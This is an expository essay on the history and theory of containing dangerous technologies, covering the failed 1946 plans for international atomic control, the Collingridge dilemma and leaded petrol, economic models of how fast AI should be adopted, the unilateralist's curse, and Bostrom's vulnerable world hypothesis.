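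Ownership would have removed the need to judge anyone's intentions. Under an inspection treaty, a government that opened a uranium mine could say it wanted electricity, and other countries would have to prove otherwise. Under the Board's plan, opening the mine would itself be a violation, whatever the purpose. It would also give other countries early warning, because a country with only a mine still has most of the work of making a bomb ahead of it. The Board thought this work was too large to hide.

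A government might instead seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The Board therefore proposed spreading the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system broke down, other countries would have plants to seize too. Acheson and Conant described the plan mainly as a "warning device" that would alert other governments that a race had begun while they still had time to respond. The plan would not have made atomic weapons impossible. Its aim was more realistic than abolition, but the warning would be useful only if governments were prepared to act on it.

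The Board also tried to avoid the kind of delay Ogburn had described, in which laws fall behind inventions. It wanted the Authority to work at the forefront of nuclear research so that its staff would understand new dangers as they appeared. The research would also attract people whom a police force could not.

The weakest part of the plan was denaturing, which meant mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel. This was meant to make the fuel unsuitable for bombs but leave it usable in a power station. The Board admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process, and that new discoveries might make even denatured material explosive. It still relied on denaturing to justify leaving power reactors under national control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and scientists outside the Board criticized this soon after the report came out. Wu found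 26 years later that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice.

### Baruch adds punishment

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He brought in bankers and a mining engineer as advisers, and the members of the Board and of Acheson's committee declined to continue under him. He presented his version to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

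Baruch kept the international authority but weakened its control over mining. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and his own engineer doubted that any authority could manage all the world's sources of uranium. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would own the mined uranium, but companies and governments could keep running the mines under its supervision. A national mine would therefore no longer be a warning sign in itself, and inspectors would again have to make sure that none of its output went missing.

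Baruch's main addition was enforcement. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto on such punishment. He reasoned that a treaty would mean little if a country that broke it could veto the penalty. But Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought the veto didn't matter. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and the other powers could go to war without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with them. The demand still hurt the negotiations. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the United Nations, and Baruch had told the American public so often that giving up the veto was essential that he could hardly drop the demand.

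Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that began with disarmament. Countries would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws. Meanwhile, United Nations committees would consider how to exchange scientific information and ensure that countries complied, and the veto would remain. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and objected that inspection violated national sovereignty.

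### Which step comes first?

The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. Baruch's plan would begin with a survey of uranium resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. This order mattered because, halfway through, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners where its mines and laboratories were, while the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace made the same point to Truman at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

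Gromyko's plan would expose the United States first, because it would have to destroy its bombs in three months, before anyone had set up a working system for finding secret programmes. This alarmed Washington because, as Bush had already explained, the Americans would be the weaker side in Europe without the bomb. The US Army had discharged nearly 7 million soldiers by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept very large forces.

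Two sides can sometimes disarm in equal steps, for example by each scrapping a ship. This was harder in 1946 because the United States had bombs while the Soviet Union had secrets and ground troops, and the Soviets could not take back a secret once an inspector had seen it. The Board of Consultants left the stages for carrying out its plan out of the first draft because it thought that writing in distrust of other countries would spoil the plan. Acheson's committee insisted on adding them, and the Board then described them only in general terms.

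Zaidi and Dafoe identify another obstacle that better ordering would not have removed. Any inspection thorough enough to detect a hidden Soviet programme, and so reassure the Americans, would also have revealed where to drop American bombs. They draw here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who treat this conflict between transparency and security as a general reason why arms control is rare.

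On 30 December 1946, the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No plan could work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions were enough to block this one. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but it would not accept resident inspectors and offered almost nothing on undeclared plants. The Commission recorded a stalemate in May 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November 1949.

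### How long would the monopoly last?

How urgent this was depended on when the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. The table compares several American forecasts with the date of the first Soviet test.

| Source | Date of forecast | What it predicted | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Others could catch up in three or four years | 1947–48 |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Others could overcome the American head start in three or four years | 1948–49 |
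| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years | About 1965 |
| "Pincher" war plan | 1946 | American monopoly would probably last until 1956 | 1956 |
| First Soviet test | | | August 1949 |

Groves had two reasons for his estimate. He thought Soviet industry was too primitive, and in 1948 he compared it to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He also believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, because he had been secretly buying up the supply. In December 1945 he claimed that the Anglo-American purchasing organization controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. This was an early attempt to contain a technology through a chokepoint, a scarce input it required. Because he treated the purchases as a state secret, few people could examine the assumption behind his forecast.

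Zaidi and Dafoe make this their main example of the damage that secrecy did. Bush, Conant and Szilard disagreed with Groves, but security rules kept them from making their case. Groves could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence, and Truman believed him. Zaidi and Dafoe also report a rough calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman, which suggests that the economic part of Groves's argument was weak. Soviet national income in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so Stalin could afford a bomb if he wanted one badly enough.

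The scientists' short forecasts were much better, though espionage makes them look slightly more accurate than they were. They were estimating what a capable country could do on its own, but the Soviet Union also had spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb. Historians still disagree about how much time espionage saved. The weapons scientist Herbert York, whom Wu quotes, observed that doing something a second time is always easier, even for people who know only that someone has done it before. On that view, the most useful secret was that a bomb could be built, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima.

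The government also gave away some secrets on purpose. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the project had worked. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the cost and make clear what people could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford, where the project made plutonium, and Groves had the passage removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

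The long forecasts also made agreement less attractive. An official who expected twenty years of monopoly had little reason to trade it away in 1946. Many officials were so confident that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests.

### Could international control have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have changed the result. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Groves and most of the US military wanted to keep the weapon, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required serious concessions. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, reduced what trust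 remained. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe also write that hardly anyone involved saw the whole problem. In January 1946, military planners assumed they would need 196 atomic bombs, but the United States still had only about seven at the end of that year. Many scientists in 1946 put more effort into the domestic fight over whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy than into studying the international plan. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe are more struck by how far the idea of international control got. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world formally proposed to hand it over, under conditions, to an international body. They attribute this to the shock of the war and the bomb, the prestige of the scientists, and the support of cautious politicians who saw some advantage in it.

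Their evidence is stronger for the American side than for the Soviet, as they acknowledge, and it all comes from a single case. Most of it also concerns 1945 and 1946, so it doesn't settle whether an earlier approach would have done better. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of Britain's atomic programme, thought that the failure to tell Stalin about the bomb during the war had doomed the later talks, although she allowed that they might have failed anyway. Her view is close to a defence of Bohr. But Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. An Anglo-American approach would have shown him good faith but told him little, and nothing in his later conduct suggests that he would have shown good faith in return. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

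Oppenheimer blamed both the Soviet Union and the United States. In a January 1948 article quoted in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a short history for a Los Alamos magazine, he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer". But he also thought that the United States should have dealt directly with the Soviet leadership, and that American politicians had praised openness while guarding their secrets.

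With agreement out of reach, some people proposed enforcing control by war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, argued for threatening war. The United States was in no position to carry out such a threat. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, poor intelligence about where to aim them, and a public tired of fighting. Talk of preventive war became more common in Washington in 1950 and 1951, after the Soviet test, but Acheson, by then Secretary of State, was among those who resisted it.

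### What they understood and what they missed

The people who built the atomic bomb had an explicit theory of containment and got a version of it adopted as American policy, so Suleyman's remark that one rarely hears anything about containing technology does not apply to them. They knew that a scientific monopoly is temporary, that peaceful and military uses can share the same equipment, and that a regulator needs to understand the technology as well as its makers do. The Board's best idea, which applies well beyond uranium, was to identify an early step that every dangerous project must take and forbid it whatever its purpose, so that nobody has to prove what the step was for.

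The idea depends on finding such a step, and the Board was unlucky. In 1946 people thought usable uranium was rare, but by the 1950s, Summerscales writes, prospectors had found so much that controlling all the mines was no longer practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries own, which is close to the arrangement the Board had rejected.

The Board also thought almost entirely about governments. It assumed that making a bomb would always take an effort too large to hide. Wu noted in 1972 that it had given little thought to a black market in nuclear material, which would let a buyer make a bomb without the mines and factories. Like the Board, the United Nations discussions concentrated on keeping bombs from spreading, and they paid little attention to reactor accidents and environmental damage.

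Their largest mistake was about what would happen if they failed to control the bomb. Baruch told the Commission that its choice was "World Peace or World Destruction", and many of the scientists spoke in similar terms. Neither followed. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build hydrogen bombs, Britain, France and China had tested atomic weapons by 1964, and governments produced well over 50,000 warheads during the Cold War, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Deterrence or luck may explain this, but the plans of 1946 did not provide for a world in which countries lived with the bomb under mutual threat.

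## Why does control tend to come too late?

The scientists who planned the control of atomic energy had the advantage of knowing what the main harm would be before anyone had built a bomb. Most inventors and regulators start without that knowledge, a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, examined in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom meet both conditions at once. While a technology is young, they could change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control, and most people now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

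Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. These effects are now obvious but hard to change. William Ogburn had described a similar delay in the 1920s, but he expected laws to catch up with inventions eventually. Collingridge added that the delay makes catching up harder, because people keep building around the technology while they wait.

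### Why better forecasting is not enough

Collingridge thought that trying to predict the effects of new technologies sooner by studying them harder would fail. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and picks the option with the best average result. This works for risks such as house fires, where people know what can go wrong and roughly how often. Early in a technology's life, people cannot even list the outcomes. Nobody in 1908 could have put a probability on photochemical smog, because the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace it to car exhaust until the 1950s. Collingridge called this condition ignorance, to distinguish it from risk. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people can never prove a decision right and should therefore concentrate on finding their errors.

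Croy objects that knowledge comes in degrees. A forecaster in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but could foresee far more than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that new machines often do harm in familiar ways, through fumes, waste or energy use, and that even disruptive inventions use the same chemical elements. In such cases, regulators can judge the danger without fully understanding the machine. These objections limit the information problem to technologies that do harm in unfamiliar ways, or whose effects depend on how millions of people choose to use them.

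### Lead in petrol

Collingridge's explanation of the power problem begins with entrenchment, in which other things come to depend more and more on a technology. Lead in petrol is one of his examples.

In 1921 researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that a lead compound stopped engine "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. They already knew of other additives that worked, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, but they believed that lead would make more money. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and 1924. Soon afterwards, a fatal refinery accident drew newspapers' attention to the poison (Kovarik, 1994, *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*). Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious diseases. The European Environment Agency's *Lead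 in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that he predicted conditions would grow worse very gradually. The United States nevertheless settled on leaded petrol as its main motor fuel in 1925.

Other industries then adapted to the lead additive. Carmakers designed engines with higher compression, which ran well only on fuel that resisted knock, and refiners planned their plants to supply that fuel. In 1921 a chemist could have changed the recipe, but by the time governments began large-scale phase-outs fifty years later, removing the lead meant changing refineries, filling stations and engines together.

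In the 1930s Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead, also advised the company that sold the additive. His findings determined the official limit for safe exposure, which was wrong. The domination of a field by a few experts became known as the "Kehoe problem". It is an example of what Collingridge called dogmatism, the many ways people committed to a technology avoid criticism of it. Secrecy rules help them, and so does unequal funding, since an industry can usually afford more experts than its critics.

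Lead fits only half of the dilemma well. Henderson gave his warning a couple of years after the product went on sale, and people who wanted an alternative could name one. They lacked proof that small doses did harm, and officials willing to act without it. The information problem is therefore partly about whom officials believe, and more research alone would not have solved that while one man dominated the research.

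### Competition, lead times and scale

Competition can make a technology hard to change even before much depends on it. When rival firms or states believe that one design will prevail, they compete to improve it and stop exploring others. Each may be highly inventive, but together they leave society with few alternatives if that design turns out to be a mistake.

Collingridge studied the effects of size in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. These projects take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialized infrastructure. Suppose a new kind of power station takes ten years to build. Its owners cannot learn from running it until it is finished, and by then they may have ordered several more. A large station may produce cheaper electricity than many small ones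 if all goes well. But if the design is faulty, the owners discover the fault late, when most of their money is tied up in the station.

Collingridge also used energy planning to show how such systems can seem to justify themselves. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain his example, which he called the hedging circle, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy, which seems to confirm the forecast. Small stations and energy saving then look like the riskier choice. Langdon Winner's power companies created demand by advertising, but in Collingridge's account cautious planners can produce the same result without manipulating anyone.

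### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge expected mistakes, so he favoured corrigible decisions, whose errors people can find quickly and cheaply and whose consequences they can remove at little expense. This means building many small units instead of a few large ones, keeping several designs in use, and choosing equipment that still works tolerably if the forecast is wrong. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them wastes less money. He accepted that such flexibility is usually expensive. A country that builds small power stations, for example, gives up economies of scale for flexibility it may never need.

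An invented example shows when a technology is worth the risk. Suppose it has a 0.9 probability of proving harmless, which yields a benefit of 10, and a 0.1 probability of proving harmful, in which case undoing it means a loss of C. The expected value of going ahead is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × C, or 9 − 0.1C. That is 7.5 if C is 15, zero if C is 90, and minus 3 if C is 120. The chance of harm is the same in each case, so a good bet can become a bad one simply because other things have come to depend on the technology and made it harder to remove.

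Suppose engineers can build a more flexible version, which yields 8 and costs 15 to undo, while the ordinary version yields 10 and costs 60 to undo. If the probability of harm is 0.1, the flexible version is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 15, or 5.7, and the ordinary one is worth 3, so society should accept the smaller benefit. But if the probability is only 0.01, the flexible version is worth about 7.8 and the ordinary one 9.3, so the extra flexibility isn't worth paying for.

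Collingridge said that people could judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting what would happen to it. Croy's main criticism is that whether flexibility is worth having depends on how often mistakes will occur and how serious they will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone the damage from the pollution. Urgent goals make the choice harder, since a society looking for a cure for AIDS might reasonably accept a less flexible programme that seemed likely to produce results faster. Croy would therefore ask only that some of the options under development be corrigible.

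The criticism is sound, but Collingridge's position is still useful. In the invented example, the flexible version is better whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 4 per cent, so a planner who cannot say whether it is 10 or 30 per cent can still choose correctly. Corrigibility requires some prediction, but much less than a policy that depends on foreseeing the harm itself.

It fails altogether when nobody can undo the harm. If a released organism spreads and wipes out a species, no finite C will bring the species back, and the trial that reveals the mistake also does the damage. Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that people cannot take in small steps. That is sensible where there is another way to get the benefit, but it doesn't help people choose when every available course is irreversible.

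### How slowly should society adopt?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which mistakes may be permanent and knowledge improves with time. Each of its many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster will reveal it at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes the flaw seem less likely.

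For a simple case in which the new technology suits every sector equally well, a planner should let a sector switch when

N − O > h × s × [O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's current output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, h is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and s is the chance that the sector would then be stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the value of the old technology's future output plus the net harm of continuing with the new one. The damage, d, is expressed as a multiple of the new technology's output. The planner discounts the future at rate r, and the old and new technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N.

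If the damage exceeds the output (d > 1), faster growth of the new technology should eventually make adoption slower. As g_N approaches r, the formula's last denominator shrinks and the possible loss becomes enormous. The benefits also become enormous, but they lie mostly in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of them. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

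Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 per cent initial chance that the flaw exists, an average wait of 20 years before it shows, and a one-in-two chance that a sector is stuck with the technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these values, 20 years without the flaw showing would reduce the estimated chance that it exists from 20 to about 8 per cent. The best path of adoption starts slowly and accelerates, reaching every sector after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and after almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. These numbers are not a timetable for AI. The 20 per cent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that the right values are hugely uncertain.

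Left alone, firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation produced with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each one. A single tax on all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order. The paper therefore considers a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors decide when to adopt and bars the others until the technology has a longer safe record.

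Much depends on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however few people use the technology. Collingridge assumed nearly the opposite, that many effects appear only when a technology is widely used. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this matters with a model in which a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, may receive evidence of harm, and then chooses again. The table compares adoption in the first period with what the planner would choose if nobody could learn anything. An optimist initially expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

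| Source of knowledge | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a pessimist, unless the outlook is very bad |
| Laboratory tests or time | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

The top left cell is Collingridge's favourable case, in which people try something, find the fault and withdraw it. Gans thinks testing before use works well for medicines and building materials, but less well where the effects depend on how people respond. Researchers might find in a laboratory that a new social media algorithm is harmless to each user over a few weeks, but miss its effects on a whole society.

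His argument for moving quickly also implicitly assumes that harm will appear before the next decision. In his model, full adoption in the first period reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. Lead poisoning developed too gradually for that. A country that had adopted leaded petrol quickly to learn whether it was harmful would have had its engines and refineries in place long before it had a clear answer. How fast harm appears, compared with how fast a technology becomes entrenched, therefore matters as much as reversibility.

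### The pacing problem, and what Collingridge did not say

Writers on technology law often discuss this as the "pacing problem", the idea that innovation increasingly outruns laws and regulations. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, treats Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem with an implied solution of controlling technologies while they are young. He opposes that solution, and argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should normally be free to try new technologies, and that courts and regulators should deal with harms as they appear.

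The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma differ more than Thierer allows. The pacing problem would disappear if a legislature could pass a good law overnight. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because the legislature would not know what to prohibit on the first day, and the prohibition would still be expensive years later. The Wikipedia article *Collingridge dilemma* calls his approach "Intelligent Trial and Error", with decentralized decisions and flexible designs, and distinguishes it from the precautionary principle. He did not propose broad early prohibitions. Like Thierer, he expected people to learn from experience, but they differ on whether society must take steps in advance so that it can still act on what it learns.

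Thierer is right that early control has a downside that is easy to overlook. In the invented example, a ban when C is 15 forgoes an expected gain of 7.5, and nobody sees what they have lost. Gans cites evidence that caution can discourage inventors. Patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. But courts impose liability after harm has occurred, and Thierer prefers remedies of that kind. Waiting for harm before acting still discourages inventors if they expect lawsuits.

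Genus and Stirling think that even Collingridge's admirers have neglected most of what he wrote. They say that writers on responsible innovation, which aims to bring social concerns into research early, regularly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his arguments about competition, expert dogmatism and scale. They base this on their reading of the literature and give many examples, but they do not measure the neglect. It matters because someone who knows only the dilemma might conclude that more foresight is the answer, whereas Collingridge explains in the rest of the book why foresight is not enough and who benefits from keeping a technology inflexible.

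They also complain that Collingridge wanted every group a technology affects to take part in decisions and have a veto, but did not say how to identify those groups or protect them from stronger interests. They add that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, where delay does damage and large changes are needed. Other critics accused him of treating technology as separate from society. He answered in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side.

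### Ways out in practice

Governments do control many technological risks, so the dilemma cannot be as severe as its starkest version suggests. Parson argues that they succeed when either knowledge or control is strong enough to make up for weakness in the other. With ordinary pollution, regulators usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but they understand the harm well and can tighten the rules as cleaner engines become available. He admits that this works only if nature can recover in the meantime.

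Parson's most provocative example is nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the strongest case of the dilemma. Engineers could not calculate the chance of a rare accident with much confidence. But there were few plants, competent organizations ran most of them, and nearly everyone agreed that safety should be strict, so designers could add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which they would need. Parson cites estimates that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the 1986 accident and will kill some 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from American coal power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. This is good evidence about safety so far, though a few decades is a short time to judge rare disasters. It does not answer Collingridge's complaint that nuclear plants are slow to build and expensive to abandon.

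Parson finds control less successful in three situations. Sometimes scientists discover that a familiar product does harm in a new way, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, and by then an industry is ready to defend it. Sometimes the harm depends mainly on behaviour, as with smartphones and careless driving. And some fields, including artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, cover so many activities that a rule aimed at the whole field will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. He expects the harder cases to become more common. When he wrote, hobbyists could already buy simple gene-editing kits for about $200, and he saw little chance of controlling such tools after they had spread.

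He proposes that governments take dangers seriously before scientists have firmly established them, and ask early on how people might want to use a new capability. He wants governments to be willing to impose controls sooner, including on some research, but to write rules that they can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. This applies Collingridge's idea of corrigibility to regulation itself. It also partly answers Thierer, because a rule that officials can easily withdraw does less damage if the danger proves imaginary.

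To allow such quick adjustments, Parson would shift some authority from legislatures to technical experts, though he acknowledges that this would raise questions of democratic accountability. Collingridge's work on dogmatism suggests that the experts may also hold on to mistaken views. For example, an expert body in the 1930s with the power to revise the rules on lead as knowledge improved would probably have taken its advice from Robert Kehoe.

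## Why is one technology harder to contain than another?

Lead was hard to take out of petrol because it was entrenched, but some things escape control before anybody depends on them. How hard a technology is to contain also depends on how many people can act without anyone's permission and what they gain by acting. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier in Australia, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped from England, thinking they could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin went ahead.

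### When one actor is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an Oxford working paper, treats Austin's rabbits as one case of a general problem. Suppose n actors can each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each independently does so with probability p. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all hold back. If p is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one acts is 23 per cent for 5 actors, 64 per cent for 20 and over 99 per cent for 100.

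With numbers like these, keeping the group small reduces the risk far more than making its members somewhat more careful. If each of the 100 actors became half as likely to act, the chance that at least one would act would still be 92 per cent. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would require each actor to become about a hundred times less likely to act.

Each actor in the paper wants to go ahead only if the step would benefit everyone, but each estimates the benefit with some random error. The most optimistic actor then decides for the whole group, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor then has about a 16 per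 cent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile, and the chance that at least one of five actors takes it is 58 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent, as Szilard's ban on publishing did. If 20 governments must all sign a treaty, and each is 95 per cent likely to do so, the chance that they all sign is only 36 per cent.

The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but governments read the same evidence, and scientists have similar training and watch what their colleagues do. If all the actors share one judgement, the probability that any of them goes ahead stays at 5 per cent, whether there is one actor or a hundred. Most real cases fall between full independence and a single shared judgement. The formula also ignores the possibility that rivals who had been holding back may follow once the first actor moves.

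It also assumes that everyone has the same p. Suppose instead that 19 of 20 laboratories would never publish and one certainly would. The average probability is still 5 per cent, but publication is now certain. A regulator who knows only how the average laboratory behaves therefore knows little about the danger.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They might take a majority vote, defer to an existing institution, or act only when their own estimate is well above zero. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, since someone chosen for an irrelevant reason is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

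The paper concedes that this principle fits awkwardly with history, since following it would apparently have meant that Galileo obeyed the Church and Daniel Ellsberg kept the Pentagon Papers secret. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, draws attention to this concession. But the case for conformity is much stronger when one person's mistake is permanent, as it was with the rabbits. If Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers could have kept arguing with him and corrected the error.

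### When holding back means losing

Competitors may adopt a technology even when they all agree it is bad, unlike Bostrom's actors, who disagree about what is good for everyone. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition selects technologies regardless of what people prefer. A state that refuses a better weapon may lose a war to one that accepts it, and a firm that refuses a cheaper process may lose its customers. The survivors are then mostly adopters, and others who foresee this adopt the technology before they are forced to. Dafoe called this theory military-economic adaptationism. It explains how technological determinism could work through people's decisions, without technology having a will of its own.

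The argument holds only if rivals are free to compete, the technology gives its users an advantage in war or trade, and those who refuse it lose enough to disappear or change their minds. Selection also takes time. If nine of ten countries with equal economies reject a technology and grow at 2 per cent a year, while the tenth adopts it and grows at 3 per cent, the tenth country's share of their combined output rises from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent over a century. That is a large change, but the other nine have a hundred years to keep refusing or to negotiate. Dafoe accepted that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales of analysis, much as Misa had suggested.

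Military pressure can quickly lead a country to adopt technology it had kept out. The Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreign technology out of Japan for over two centuries, while no strong power threatened the country. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a Western-style army and modern industries within about fifty years.

Competition favours only the dangerous technologies that help people win. If generals find a weapon unreliable, or as dangerous to their own troops as to the enemy, rivals lose little by giving it up together.

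### Easy nukes

Bostrom considers the number of actors and their motives together in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

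In this imagined history, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the idea. The government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed students would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed, because in any large population a few people will want to do it out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what happens. He writes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

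The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out acts that almost everyone condemns.
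- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

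Easy nukes are one of four ways he thinks a technology could cause such a disaster. A weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, so even cautious governments would feel pressure to attack. Millions of people might each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as saving money, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or a technology's makers might miscalculate its risk. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

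The more damage a single weapon can do, the harder it must be to make for the world to be safe. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five moderately skilled people could make in a year. If it were a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a pathogen that could kill billions, civilization might not last more than a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

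### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom does not think changing people's motives would help much against easy nukes. If even a handful of people can do the damage, halving the number who want to may leave the danger almost as large. Controlling materials fails when they are everywhere. The remaining option is to stop people as they prepare to act, and he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" that might do this. Everyone would wear a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software would classify what the wearer was doing, and officers could question anyone who looked suspicious or send the police. He calculates that watching the whole world would cost about $140 a person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would have to take part, since people could safely prepare an attack in any country without the system.

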